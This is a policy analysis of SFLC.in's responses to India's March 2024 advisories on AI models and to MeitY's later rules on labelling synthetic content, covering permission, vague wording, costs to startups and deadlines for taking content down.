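# SFLC.in's response to India's 2024 government advisories on AI models

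## The two government advisories of March 2024

SFLC.in (Software Freedom Law Center, India) is a donor-supported legal organisation in New Delhi whose lawyers, policy analysts and technologists work on digital rights. In March 2024 it criticised a government advisory telling online platforms to get official permission before offering AI models still being tested. SFLC.in set out a fuller legal case in 2026, when the government proposed to make such advisories binding. Its response bears on how far a ministry can direct AI companies by letter, without a new law.

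India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) issued an advisory on 1 March 2024 and replaced it on 15 March with a version that no longer required government permission.

### Intermediaries and safe harbour

India regulates online services mainly through the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act) and the Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules (the IT Rules), which the government made under the Act in 2021. Both center on the "intermediary", which is anyone who receives, stores or transmits an electronic record for somebody else, or provides a service connected with that record. The law firm Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan lists the statute's examples, which include telecom companies, web hosts, search engines, online marketplaces and cyber cafes. Tripathy (2024), in *Analysis*, explains that a social media company with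 5 million registered users in India belongs to a special class called "significant social media intermediary".

Section 79 of the IT Act gives intermediaries a safe harbour. If a user uploads a defamatory video, the user is liable for it but the platform is not, as long as it has met certain conditions. The relevant condition here is "due diligence", meaning the duties in Rule 3 of the IT Rules. Under Rule 3(1)(b), an intermediary must make "reasonable efforts" to keep its users from posting eleven kinds of content. Lexplosion's *MEITY publishes revised Advisory on deployment of AI models by intermediaries* reproduces the list as it stood in March 2024. The list includes obscene material, content harmful to children, infringements of copyright and trademark, deliberate misinformation, impersonation, threats to national security or public order, malware and certain online games. The eleventh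 item covers anything that violates any law in force.

A company that loses safe harbour loses a defence against liability for its users' posts. The loss does not itself bring a fine, but it allows a prosecutor or an injured person to proceed against the company under whatever law a post broke. The government described this consequence in a parliamentary answer of 2 February 2024, MeitY's *Regulating AI and Deepfakes* (2024), which states that intermediaries that fail in their duties become liable to action or prosecution under any applicable law, including the section of the Indian Penal Code on forgery meant to harm a reputation. For a service carrying millions of posts a day, the potential liability has no obvious limit, which helps to explain why companies pay attention to a ministry's letter about due diligence even when they doubt its legal force.

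Generative AI fits this scheme badly because safe harbour protects companies that carry other people's words, and a chatbot composes its own. Tripathy treats OpenAI, which operates ChatGPT, as an intermediary to which the advisories would apply directly. MyInd's *Indian government withdraws advisory mandating approval for new AI products* (2024), by contrast, does not count the models themselves as intermediaries. Mohanty and Sahu's *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (2024) quotes a lawyer who told them that the Act's existing definitions were "being stretched too thin" when applied to AI.

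### From deepfakes to Gemini

MeitY first addressed deepfakes, which are video, audio or images altered by AI to show things that never happened. On 26 December 2023, it sent intermediaries an advisory that mostly restated duties already in the IT Rules. According to MeitY's later summary for Parliament, the advisory told platforms to inform users about prohibited content at registration and at every login, warn them of the criminal penalties, remove misinformation and impersonation (including deepfakes), and give victims a simple way to report violations. The ministry also told platforms to block advertisements for illegal loan and betting apps, and warned that a company that failed in its due diligence would automatically lose safe harbour.

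Two months later, a user asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and the answer circulated widely online. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the minister of state for electronics and IT, wrote on X that the reply violated the IT Rules. The Wire (2024) linked the episode to an abrupt change in the government's attitude towards AI. About a week after Chandrasekhar's post, MeitY issued the first advisory.

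Chandrasekhar made the connection himself the following day. According to Rediff's *India Mandates AI Approval, Labeling*, he called the Gemini episode "very embarrassing" and said that describing a platform as under trial and unreliable was "certainly not an excuse to escape from prosecution". The advisory's most contested clause, on "under-testing / unreliable" AI, uses nearly the same words and was very likely a response to that excuse.

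Officials also gave other accounts of the advisory's origin. *AI In The Spotlight* (2024), a law-firm article published on Mondaq, reports that S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, said AI tools were producing different results in different territories, a worry with a general election weeks away. An official told Mohanty and Sahu that the advisory resulted from another agency's influence and was not MeitY's own idea. This second account deserves some caution because it rests on one anonymous remark, made after the advisory had embarrassed the government.

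### The first advisory, clause by clause

MeitY's advisory of 1 March, *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), is two pages long and signed by the ministry's group coordinator for cyber law. It opens with the accusation that intermediaries and platforms "are failing to undertake due-diligence obligations", and then "advises" all of them to do the following.

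Platforms were to ensure that AI models, software or algorithms on their systems did not permit users to share content barred by Rule 3(1)(b), or to breach any other part of the IT Act. This is stricter than Rule 3(1)(b) itself. A platform that made reasonable efforts but missed some barred content would satisfy the rule but not this requirement.

They were also to ensure that their systems did not permit "any bias or discrimination" or threaten the integrity of the electoral process, whether through AI or otherwise. Rule 3(1)(b) does not list bias or electoral integrity by name among its eleven categories, and MeitY did not define either term.

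The permission clause required anyone making under-testing or unreliable AI available to users on the "Indian Internet" both to get the "explicit permission of the Government of India" and to label the output as possibly fallible or unreliable. MeitY set out no application procedure, no test for granting or refusing permission and no deadline for its decision. The clause uses "must", although the document was an advisory. Companies "may" also use a consent pop-up, a message telling users about the possible unreliability before they proceed.

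Under the clause on user notices, companies were to explain in their terms of service that dealing in unlawful content could lead to removal of the material, suspension or closure of the account, and punishment under the applicable law. The clause was routine, since Rule 3 already required intermediaries to tell users much of this.

The tracing clause applied to any intermediary whose tools let people create or modify text, audio or video that others might use as misinformation or a deepfake. MeitY advised these companies to label the material or embed a permanent unique identifier in it. The identifier was to show that the content came from the company's system, or to identify the user, the company and the "creator or first originator" of the misinformation. "First originator" comes from Rule 4(2) of the IT Rules, which requires large social media companies to help the authorities trace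 the source of a message when investigating listed serious offences. Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan point out that the advisories extended the idea to intermediaries and platforms in general.

MeitY warned that breaches of the IT Act and the Rules could lead to prosecution under the Act and the criminal law. There is no separate penalty for ignoring the advisory. A company that launched an untested model without asking permission would have defied the advisory, but a prosecutor would still have needed to identify a provision of the Act or the Rules that it had broken.

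Finally, MeitY asked all intermediaries to comply at once and to send it an "Action Taken-cum-Status Report" within 15 days.

### What the ministers said

Founders of AI companies objected loudly over the weekend, and on Monday 4 March two ministers began publicly narrowing the advisory. Chandrasekhar wrote on X that it was aimed at "Significant platforms", that only large platforms would need permission, and that it would "not apply to startups". He called the process of permission, labelling and disclosure an "insurance policy to platforms who can otherwise be sued by consumers", according to ThePrint's *Govt clarifies on advisory asking companies to seek nod for AI platforms*.

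The insurance comparison holds only for the labelling requirement. Labelling could plausibly help a company in court, because a user who has clicked through a warning that a chatbot may be wrong has a weaker complaint when it is wrong. But MeitY did not promise that government permission would make a company immune from suits, or even that it would count in the company's favour.

Ashwini Vaishnaw, the cabinet minister in charge of MeitY, described the advisory's scope differently from Chandrasekhar. The Wire reports him saying that it would apply to social media platforms but not to platforms working in healthcare or agriculture, and that it was not a "regulatory framework", only advice to test a model before launching it. *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024), by the law firm AZB & Partners, says he also confirmed that the advisory was not binding.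 A large company offering a standalone chatbot and no social network would need permission on Chandrasekhar's account but would be outside the advisory on Vaishnaw's.

Neither version had any basis in the document, which was addressed to "all intermediaries / platforms", set no size threshold and did not mention startups. In Tripathy's view, the posts had no statutory effect and were only evidence of what the government intended.

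### The revised advisory

On 15 March, a day before the status reports were due, MeitY issued a new advisory "in supersession" of the old one. The table below compares the two. Its information on the revised text comes from passages quoted by Deccan Herald (2024) and MyInd, and from clause-by-clause notes by two law firms, AZB & Partners and JSA (*Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models*, 2024).

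| Subject | First advisory, 1 March | Revised advisory, 15 March |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful content | AI tools must not let users share content barred by Rule 3(1)(b) or breach the IT Act | Same duty, extended to other laws in force |
| Bias and elections | No bias, discrimination or threat to the electoral process | Unchanged |
| Under-tested or unreliable AI | Government permission and a label | Label only |
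| Warning to users | Consent pop-up suggested | Consent pop-up or an equivalent mechanism |
| User notices | Terms of service to explain the consequences of unlawful content | Unchanged in substance |
| Synthetic content | Label or permanent identifier, with tracing to the first originator | Label or permanent identifier, with tracing of any user who alters the content |
| Penalties | Prosecution for breaches of the IT Act or IT Rules | Unchanged in substance |
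| Report to MeitY | Within 15 days | None |
| Compliance | Immediate | Immediate |

MeitY therefore withdrew the permission and reporting requirements and kept nearly everything else. It also extended the labelling clause to cover "further development on such models" as well as the models themselves, which on its face includes a small firm adapting someone else's model. JSA also counts the reference to other laws as an expansion, though it is probably a modest one, since the eleventh item of Rule 3(1)(b) already covered content that violates any law.

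Commentators disagree about the tracing clause in the second advisory. Lexplosion says the identifier must still reveal the "first originator", and Khan (2024), in *MeitY revises advisory on AI and removes requirement of consent*, quotes a passage that agrees. But Khan's quotation matches the 1 March text word for word, and both advisories carried the same file number, so the two could easily have been confused. MyInd reports that the phrase was removed. Its evidence is better because it quotes a sentence absent from the first advisory, which says that if a user makes changes, the metadata should enable "identification of such user or computer resource that has effected such change". The second advisory therefore kept a tracing duty but changed its target from the first originator to the user or computer resource that made the change.

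Accounts also differ on who received the revised advisory. MyInd names eight recipients, the same ones that had received the two earlier advisories: Google (owner of YouTube and maker of Gemini), Microsoft (owner of LinkedIn and a partner of OpenAI), ShareChat, Snapchat, Twitter, WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook. AZB & Partners describe it as issued to all intermediaries and platforms. Both can be right, as Khan explains, because MyInd lists the companies that were sent the advisory, while AZB & Partners describe the class of companies its text addresses. The first advisory already covered everyone, so JSA is mistaken in saying that the revision widened the duties from "significant/large" platforms to everyone. The narrower scope existed only in the ministers' remarks. MeitY had two weeks to write those remarks into the new text but, as AZB & Partners observe, did not.

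The more serious disagreement is over permission. *AI In The Spotlight* says the revised advisory kept the approval requirement for the eight named platforms and lifted it for the rest. Muskan Modi (2024), in *Navigating MEITY's Advisory On Deployment Of AI Models*, repeats the claim a month later in very similar language, so her article adds little independent support. The clause that Deccan Herald quotes refutes both articles and shows that no company needed permission after 15 March. It allows under-tested or unreliable AI to reach users in India "only after appropriately labelling" its possible fallibility, and it makes no exception for any company. JSA, AZB & Partners and Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan all read it that way. The two articles most likely combined Chandrasekhar's statement that only large platforms needed permission with the list of eight recipients.

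The rest of the revised advisory remained in force. According to an article on Mondaq, MeitY issued another advisory on 3 September 2024, on the prompt removal of prohibited content, and described it as a continuation of those of December 2023 and 15 March 2024. Mohanty and Sahu found that the 15 March advisory was still in force in November 2024.

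## SFLC.in's first response: unclear wording and the burden on startups

SFLC.in responded briefly to the first advisory within days. Its founder, the lawyer Mishi Choudhary, commented in a 5 March 2024 article on Tech Circle, an Indian technology news site. SFLC.in relayed her comments in a one-paragraph post, *MeitY’s advisory on AI models*. Choudhary stressed the need for "clear and precise regulations" in a fast-changing industry and warned that heavy-handed rules could hold back its growth. She also accepted that the technology needs oversight. The post gives no example of an unclear term and does not mention startups.

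Choudhary had been more pointed on X the day before, replying to the "insurance policy" remark Chandrasekhar had just made about the permission process. The Wire quotes her as asking, "How can GoI [Government of India] provide insurance for a private action between parties?" She added that the state has no role in a private lawsuit. That claim is too broad, because safe harbour is a state limit on private lawsuits. But Parliament created safe harbour by statute, whereas Chandrasekhar was promising protection in a social media post.

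In April, SFLC.in's legal counsel, Arjun Adrian D'Souza, wrote in an article on the advisories for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that "untested", "significant" and "Indian Internet" had no uniform definitions. Only "Indian Internet" is MeitY's exact wording. MeitY wrote "under-testing", and "significant" comes from Chandrasekhar's posts. D'Souza also reported experts' worry that the permission requirement would stifle startups. An article under his own name is weaker evidence of SFLC.in's position than a formal submission would be, but SFLC.in seems not to have made one. It lists no submission on the first advisory among its AI advocacy posts, though that list has only five entries and may be incomplete.

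### The undefined words

The advisory's wording offers plenty of support for Choudhary's demand for precision. Lexplosion's *Centre re-iterates requirement for compliance with due-diligence obligations* reproduces the clauses almost word for word. The permission clause applied to "under-testing / unreliable" AI made available to "users on Indian Internet".

"Under-testing" is not standard English, and readers interpreted it differently. The broadcaster NDTV described models "under testing", which suggests models still being tested. The law firm JSA wrote "under-tested", which suggests too little testing. Chandrasekhar, in posts that Deccan Herald reported, referred to "untested" platforms. A company that has tested a chatbot for a year and is still testing it needs permission under NDTV's reading, but probably not under JSA's and certainly not under Chandrasekhar's. Since developers commonly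 keep testing a model after release, NDTV's reading would cover most AI services on the market.

The term "unreliable" was also unclear. The same clause required companies to label the "possible and inherent fallibility or unreliability" of the output. If unreliability is inherent in what these models produce, every model needs permission. If MeitY had only some models in mind, it needed to set a cut-off, such as a maximum error rate on a named test, but it did not. In *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*, Sinha (2024) argued that such terms have no legal definition and no accepted meaning in the scientific literature, which made compliance "almost impossible". The slash between the two words also left it unclear whether a thoroughly tested model that still makes mistakes was covered.

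A separate clause barred platforms from permitting "any bias or discrimination". Engineers often use "bias" to mean that a system makes more mistakes about one group of people than another, but Chandrasekhar seems to have had political slant in mind. Scroll.in's *What do a minister's threats against Google's chatbot mean for AI* recalls that in November 2023 he said bias in AI platforms violated the IT Rules, after Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, described a pro-government website as biased and unreliable. Pranesh Prakash, a fellow at Yale Law School's Information Society Project, told Scroll.in that a person who asks whether a politician is a fascist expects the answer to match her own moral views. He also pointed out that chatbots have built-in randomness, so they can answer the same question differently each time. A company could therefore test a chatbot a thousand times and estimate how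 often it gives a slanted answer, but it could not show that the system permits no bias. Prateek Waghre, then head of the Internet Freedom Foundation, another digital-rights organisation, asked how anyone would detect violations even if the government wrote a ban on bias into the IT Rules.

"Indian Internet" could mean services hosted in India, services aimed at Indian customers, or anything a person in India can open in a browser. Under the last reading, a student in Brazil who puts an experimental model on a public website needs the Indian government's permission. MeitY presumably did not intend this, but nothing in the wording excludes it.

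Under a permission requirement, a company has to know before launch whether it is covered, and MeitY named nobody who could tell it. Indian law has other open-ended standards, such as the "reasonable efforts" that Rule 3(1)(b) of the IT Rules requires of platforms, but a company can make a reasonable effort and defend it later if someone complains. Loose wording does have an advantage, because AI changes quickly and a rule tied to a particular test or model size would soon be out of date.

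### A small firm with weekly updates

Suppose a five-person firm in Pune downloads an open model, one that anyone may copy and modify. The firm fine-tunes the model, or trains it further, on questions and answers about crop disease. It offers the result to farmers through an app and releases an improved version every Monday.

The firm must first work out whether the advisory applies to it. The app writes its own answers and does not carry messages between users, so the firm may not be an intermediary. It might still be a "platform", which the IT Act does not explicitly define, as Khaitan & Co's *MeitY Advisory Kickstarts a New Regime for AI in India* points out. If the firm is a platform, it must decide whether its model is "under-testing" or "unreliable". The firm tests each version partly by watching how farmers use it, and the model sometimes misidentifies diseases, so a cautious lawyer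 would tell the firm to apply for permission.

It is harder to tell when the firm must apply. It clearly needs permission before its first release, but each Monday's version is a slightly different model, and MeitY did not explain whether permission for one version covered the next. If each version needed its own permission, the firm would have to file 52 applications a year. If officials took 30 days over each, the firm would have about four newer versions waiting by the time they approved the first. The firm could avoid this by updating less often, but then farmers would keep getting wrong answers that it already knew how to correct. MeitY also did not say whether permission obtained by the original model's developer would cover the firm's modified copy.

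The advisory names only the "Government of India" as the body to ask for permission. In his post of 4 March, Chandrasekhar indicated that applications should go to MeitY, but he didn't specify an office or a form. Hasgeek's *AI ecosystem feedback on MeitY’s Advisory*, which gathers the concerns of Indian developers, founders, lawyers and policy analysts, lists the lack of a channel and process for applying among its complaints.

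The largest gap is the lack of a stated standard for approval. An article on Mondaq mentions a proposal that applicants might have to demonstrate their product or put it through a stress test. Neither would help the Pune firm much without a pass mark, because it would not know whether to show that its model identifies 80% of crop diseases correctly or 99%, or that it refuses to discuss the prime minister.

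The revised advisory of 15 March made the firm's position much easier, although MeitY defined none of these words in it. The firm no longer needed permission and only had to label its output as possibly unreliable. If in doubt, it could add the warning at almost no cost. D'Souza welcomed the change in his IAPP article, writing that the second advisory "alleviated concerns" and reflected "the correct approach". His approval makes sense for the permission clause, where vagueness had been expensive, but it is harder to justify for the ban on "any bias", which MeitY kept and which no label can satisfy. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) still rates the revised advisory's scope as less clear than that of legislation or formally notified rules.

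### The exemption for startups

Founders had objected to the first advisory mainly because of its permission requirement. Bindu Reddy, the chief executive of Abacus.AI, complained that "you now need approval for merely deploying a 7b open-source model", according to The Wire. (A "7b" model has seven billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, which is small by industry standards.) She predicted forms in triplicate and said that this was how monopolies thrive. Pratik Desai, who founded the farming company Kissan AI, had been training a low-cost model to recognise pests and diseases, and called the news "terrible and demotivating". Both had a commercial interest in light regulation, and Reddy overstated the rule when she said that every company deploying generative AI needed approval. But her reading was a reasonable precaution, given how many models the word "unreliable" could cover.

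Chandrasekhar's exemption for startups had some merit. It came within three days and addressed the founders' main fear. It also makes sense to base a rule about elections on a service's size, since a false answer on a service with 100 million users does more damage than the same answer on one with a thousand. And Chandrasekhar was a minister in the department that issued the advisory, so officials would probably have hesitated to pursue a startup after he had publicly exempted it.

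He had also defended the idea behind the requirement. The Wire quotes him asking why AI had no guardrails between the laboratory and the public when cars and microprocessors did. This is a fair question, and it is compatible with Choudhary's position because she accepts oversight. But the comparison with cars also supports her call for precision, because a carmaker can read the safety standards before building a car.

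The exemption's main weakness was that it was unclear who qualified. Deccan Herald reported that Desai called it "a good start" and asked for revenue and user numbers that would define a startup. Sinha supposed that Chandrasekhar meant "significant social media intermediaries" when he said "significant platforms". The threshold for that category, 5 million users, would have been clear, but it was designed for social networks, so a company with a popular chatbot and no social network would fall outside the category, however large.

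Many developers, such as a university laboratory, a hobbyist or a 20-year-old software company with 80 employees, are neither large platforms nor startups. Chandrasekhar's wording also left it unclear whether startups were exempt from the whole advisory or only from the permission clause. If they were exempt only from the permission clause, the Pune firm would still have had to prevent any bias, label its output and send MeitY a status report by 16 March. A startup that sold its model to a large platform might have gained nothing from the exemption, because the platform would have needed permission before using the model.

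Other critics also found the ministers' explanations unhelpful. Hasgeek's document questioned whether posts on X were legally binding when the ministry had not officially announced their contents. Nachiappan (2024) wrote in *India's Nimble AI Approach* that the clarifications "muddied the waters further". Sinha objected instead that if permission really was a kind of insurance, the government was denying it to smaller companies. SFLC.in's post does not discuss the exemption, and Choudhary's reply on X concerned only the insurance claim.

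### The cost argument of 2026

SFLC.in made its own argument about small companies two years later, on a different subject. On 30 March 2026, MeitY proposed amendments to the IT Rules. One of them, draft Rule 8(1), would extend part of the government's oversight of online news publishers to news and current affairs posted by ordinary users. In its comments on the draft, SFLC.in objected that the definition of such content was so broad that platforms could not easily tell what it covered, and that they might need automated monitoring, legal review and rapid-response systems to avoid liability. It argued that large platforms could absorb the cost, but that smaller platforms and startups were "far less equipped to do so" and some might scale back or leave the market.

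This argument concerns news content, not permission to launch AI models, but its economic logic also applies to the first advisory because some compliance costs are much the same whatever a company's size. If lawyers and testing cost 5 million rupees a year, that is 25% of the revenue of a startup earning 20 million rupees, but 0.05% of the revenue of a company earning 10 billion. Vague rules make this worse because a small company has to guess at the meaning of a clause that a large one can pay lawyers to interpret.

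In one respect, the permission requirement would have been harder on small firms than draft Rule 8(1). Monitoring news costs a small platform less because it has fewer posts, but the cost of seeking permission grows with the number of releases, and the Pune firm might release as many versions in a year as Google. It would also have less money to cover its expenses while it waited for an answer.

The argument is weaker in other respects. If officials had honoured Chandrasekhar's exemption, most startups would have avoided the cost of applying. SFLC.in supports its 2026 prediction with no cost estimates and names no company that had left the market over similar rules, so the prediction is best read as a plausible forecast. The permission requirement lasted only two weeks, too short to show whether the founders' fears were justified. The argument is weakest against the revised advisory's warning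 label, which costs a startup very little. It is stronger against the duty to embed permanent identifiers in synthetic content, which takes engineering work and applied to companies of every size under MeitY's advisory.

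## What SFLC.in asked for instead, 2024 to early 2026

Thirteen days after MeitY issued the revised advisory, SFLC.in was itself asking for labels on AI-generated content.

### The election letters

India was due to vote between 19 April and 1 June 2024. On 7 March SFLC.in held a panel on deepfakes and other digital threats to the election. On 28 March it wrote to the Election Commission, the constitutional body that runs the country's elections, and to Google, Meta, Snap, OpenAI and X. SFLC.in's *Joint Letters to ECI and Platform Companies on Generative AI* (2024) reproduces the text. The Internet Freedom Foundation co-signed, and Access Now, an international digital-rights group, joined the letter to the Commission.

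SFLC.in asked the Election Commission to use its power over elections under Article 324 of the Constitution to direct each platform to identify the "systemic risks" its services posed to the election, set up an internal election task force, and adopt "reasonable, proportionate, and effective" measures against misleading AI content. It suggested five measures: access to official information about voting, media-literacy programmes, fact-checking labels, tools for checking where information came from, and labels that clearly distinguish AI-generated and manipulated media.

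The letters do not mention MeitY's 2024 advisories, although four of the five companies were among the recipients of the revised one. The two labelling proposals overlap, but SFLC.in wanted a label to tell viewers what they are looking at, while MeitY also wanted to identify any user who altered the content. IPRMENTLAW welcomed this as a way to find and punish the makers of deepfakes. A voter needs to know that a video is fake but not who edited it, and an anonymous satirist would be much safer under SFLC.in's version.

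However, SFLC.in's wording was no more precise than MeitY's. "Reasonable, proportionate, and effective" leaves a company unsure what to do, much as "unreliable" did, and SFLC.in used the phrase only three weeks after Choudhary called for precision. Vague wording matters less in a request to a company, but SFLC.in also asked the Commission to turn the request into a direction.

### The Meta AI letter

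SFLC.in made a much stronger request in a letter of 9 July 2024, urging MeitY to "forthwith stop" the rollout of Meta AI in India. Meta had recently launched the assistant, which answers questions and drafts text, inside WhatsApp, Facebook, Instagram and Messenger. The letter does not mention the advisories.

SFLC.in complained about Meta's stated plan to train the assistant on publicly available posts, including those of people who did not use its platforms, and called the process for opting out "long-winded and obfuscating". It pointed out that Ireland's data-protection regulator had stalled the rollout there and that Brazil's had suspended the privacy policy that allowed such training. Unlike EU law, Indian law did not require an opt-out, and India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 was not yet in operation.

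This is hard to reconcile with Choudhary's warning against heavy-handed rules. SFLC.in named no statute that would let MeitY halt the product. The Irish and Brazilian regulators were enforcing data-protection laws, but SFLC.in itself argued that India had none in operation. It cited the Supreme Court's 2017 *Puttaswamy* judgment, which recognised a right to privacy, but that judgment does not by itself give a ministry the power to stop a company's service. Even the 2023 Act would have helped only partly, because section 3 exempts personal data that people have made public themselves.

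In SFLC.in's favour, the letter concerned one company, one practice and one identifiable right, whereas the first advisory covered every "unreliable" model in the country. Delay also had a drawback, because a person's data is difficult to remove from a model after training. The Federal's *India's AI governance guidelines* (2026) reports that the 2023 Act came into operation only in November 2025, sixteen months after the letter. On balance, the complaint fits SFLC.in's earlier position, but the remedy does not. A pause in training on Indians' posts until Meta offered a simple opt-out would have met the privacy concern and left the assistant running.

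### The 2025 recommendations

SFLC.in next commented on AI policy in general. In January 2025, MeitY published a subcommittee's report on AI governance, which, according to Mondaq (2025), called for a unified approach across the whole government. In the introduction to its recommendations of 27 February 2025, SFLC.in recognises the government's efforts to "build discourse and invite comments", but does not mention the 2024 advisories or take a position on legislation, liability or voluntary measures.

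SFLC.in's other documents are more informative about its position. The election letters show that SFLC.in was willing to seek voluntary action from companies, and its comments on the draft labelling rules later in 2025 set out views on legislation and liability. The government's eventual guidelines were light-touch. Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026) describes them as based on principles and as putting "innovation over restraint". MeitY imposed binding duties through the IT Rules instead.

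### From advisory to draft rules

On 22 October 2025 MeitY published draft amendments to the IT Rules on "synthetically generated information", its term for content made or altered by AI or similar tools. Legal60's *Meity’s New AI Rulebook Signals a Regulatory Shift* (2026) traces the resulting rules back to the March 2024 advisories, in which MeitY first expressly addressed AI systems. The labelling clause changed considerably before the rules were final.

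| | Revised advisory, March 2024 | Draft rules, October 2025 | Final rules, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content covered | Text, audio and video that could serve as misinformation or a deepfake | On SFLC.in's reading, anything a computer helped to make or alter | Realistic audio, images and video, but not text or routine editing |
| Marking | Label or permanent identifier | Label or permanent identifier, covering 10% of an image or placed in the first 10% of a recording | Prominent label, with permanent metadata or identifier |
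| What the identifier reveals | The company's system, and any user or system that altered the content | The company's system | The company's system |
| Legal status | Advisory | Proposal | Binding |

Under the 10% requirement, a label spanning the full width of a phone video 1,920 pixels high would have to be 192 pixels high. Nishith Desai Associates (2025) note that the largest social media companies would also have to ask users whether each upload was synthetic, and use tools to verify the answer.

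SFLC.in called the ministry's aim "commendable" but its solution "impractical and overbroad". It argued that the definition could cover a sharpened photograph or a summarised text, and that platforms unsure of its limits would remove lawful speech. Tattle (2025), an Indian civic-technology group, gave the example of text edited with an AI spell-checker and concluded that most online content would need a label.

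SFLC.in also argued that the draft could not legally apply to ChatGPT, Perplexity or Claude, because they generate content and so are not intermediaries. The government would need to amend the IT Act, not just the rules made under it, to cover them. The same objection applies to the 2024 advisories, but SFLC.in did not mention them when it made this argument.

The argument is good for a standalone chatbot but weaker for a company like Google, which generates videos and also hosts its users' videos. Google is plainly an intermediary for the hosting. The Act's reference to services connected with a record could arguably cover a tool that retouches a user's own photograph. Falling outside the definition also has a drawback for a chatbot company, which then has no safe harbour and may have to answer directly for what its product writes. SFLC.in had taken a different position in March 2024, when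 its letter to OpenAI cited the removal duties of intermediaries and the risk of losing safe harbour. This was probably an oversight, since SFLC.in used the same passage for all five companies.

SFLC.in pointed to the Election Commission's advisory of 24 October 2025 as a better model. This too required labels, but only from parties, candidates and their campaign managers. Campaigns could not use unlawful content that misrepresented a person's identity, appearance or voice without consent. They had to take down offending material within three hours of noticing it or receiving a report, and keep records of who had created each AI-generated item. SFLC.in therefore did not object in principle to advisories, labels or short deadlines. It wanted a defined harm and a duty on the people responsible for it. A platform usually has to guess whether a party had permission to clone a politician's voice,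 which the party itself knows.

### The binding rules of February 2026

MeitY notified the final rules on 10 February 2026 and brought them into force on 20 February, giving companies ten days to prepare. It replaced the 10% requirement with "prominent visibility", exempted good-faith editing and left out text. Gemini's 2024 answer about Modi, which led to the advisories, was text, so the same answer would need no label under these rules.

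The rules also require companies whose tools can produce synthetic media to take technical measures against unlawful output, including child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent and false documents. Lawful synthetic media needs only the label and metadata.

*SFLC Initial Comments on 2026 SGI Rules* (2026) welcomes the two exemptions, the separation of lawful from unlawful content, and the use of "technical feasibility" as the limit on what companies must do. The exemptions met part of SFLC.in's complaint about overbreadth. Tattle had made a similar complaint, and nothing indicates whose comments persuaded the ministry. SFLC.in's summary of its position does not mention the 2024 advisories.

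SFLC.in objected that the final rules still treated AI tools as intermediaries. It also objected that they let platforms give a complainant information about the user who had broken the rules, without prescribing a procedure. The final rules dropped the advisory's tracing of users through metadata, but users can now lose their anonymity through these disclosures. SFLC.in also objected that a platform could lose safe harbour for failing to act on unlabelled or unlawful synthetic content once it was merely aware of it, which would encourage constant monitoring.

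SFLC.in's main free-speech objection was to the new deadlines. DW reported that platforms now have three hours, down from 36, to remove content at the authorities' request. According to Legal60, the limit is two hours for complaints about nudity, impersonation or morphed images. In its letters of March 2024, SFLC.in had put the limit for sexual deepfakes at 24 hours. In its view, the shorter deadlines eliminate human review and lead platforms to censor too much, because they apply to every kind of violation.

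If a small forum with one moderator receives an order at 11 p.m., it has until 2 a.m. to comply, so it must pay for night staff, automate its removals or risk its safe harbour. Automation is likely to be the cheapest option. Fast removal can still matter, because a leaked intimate image, or a fake video of a candidate released on the eve of a vote, does most of its damage within hours.

SFLC.in's argument is strongest against the two-hour limit, because anyone can complain and the platform has to decide whether the complaint is honest. The three-hour limit starts from "actual knowledge", which the Supreme Court has read to mean a court order or a government notification, so a court or the government has already judged the content. The danger then is that the order is wrong and the platform has almost no time to challenge it before it must comply.

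### Whether a label can be permanent

SFLC.in doubted from the start that a label could be permanent. In 2025 it wrote that identifiers cannot always survive a move from one platform to another, and it repeated the point in February 2026. On 21 April, MeitY proposed a stricter rule under which a visible label would have to stay on screen for as long as the content runs, as ThePrint's *Govt pitches continuous on-screen label for AI-generated content, extends public feedback deadline* (2026) describes. SFLC.in replied that people can digitally remove watermarks and can get around embedded metadata with a screenshot. In the same comments it mentioned MeitY's advisory on AI models, but in connection with draft Rule 3(4), the separate proposal to make advisories binding.

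The screenshot example is sound, because a screenshot copies only the picture into a new file and leaves the metadata behind. A visible label survives unless the user crops it out. A hidden watermark, which is a pattern of pixel changes that software can detect, may also survive, but a determined user can often edit it away. SFLC.in noted that Meta had raised the problem with the government's committee on deepfakes. Aryan's *AI content norms unimplementable* reported that internet companies also told MeitY the 2025 draft was technologically unviable. The companies had an obvious interest in avoiding the cost, but anyone with a phone can check the point about screenshots.

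Companies may still be able to comply. According to Legal60, the final rules say an intermediary must not enable users to modify, suppress or remove the label. A company could meet that duty by offering no removal tool and preserving the metadata in uploaded files, even if users still take screenshots. The "technical feasibility" limit that SFLC.in welcomed supports this less strict reading. A narrower form of SFLC.in's objection still applies, because MeitY set no standard for how much tampering a "permanent" label must withstand, and a company that guesses wrong may lose its safe harbour.

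SFLC.in therefore asked MeitY to specify standards in line with C2PA, an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Software that follows C2PA attaches a record to a file showing which tool made it and how later tools changed it. A cryptographic signature allows other software to detect tampering with the record. Such a standard would define what companies have to build and let platforms read each other's labels, giving the kind of precision Choudhary had asked for in 2024. But a screenshot strips out a C2PA record along with the other metadata, so C2PA does not solve the problem SFLC.in used to justify it. Tattle also found that adoption was slow. As long as many tools attach no record, a missing one is little help in judging whether a video is genuine.

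SFLC.in's examples are also weaker against the continuous label that MeitY had actually proposed. A label that stays on screen appears in any screenshot and in a ten-second clip cut from the middle of a video, where a notice in the opening seconds would be lost. A forger could still crop or blur it, but most people who forward a clip are not forgers. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* that the EU's own labelling duties would bind companies that also operate in Europe from 2 August 2026, which gives those companies a further reason to build labelling systems.

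## The 2026 plan to make advisories binding, and SFLC.in's objections on law and speech

The revised advisory dropped the permission requirement without settling whether MeitY had the power to impose it. The IT Act lets the government make rules, but an advisory is only a letter, and Vaishnaw had called the first one non-binding. Digital India's *Government has issued multiple advisories emphasizing the observance of due diligence obligations* presents such letters as reminders of duties that companies already have.

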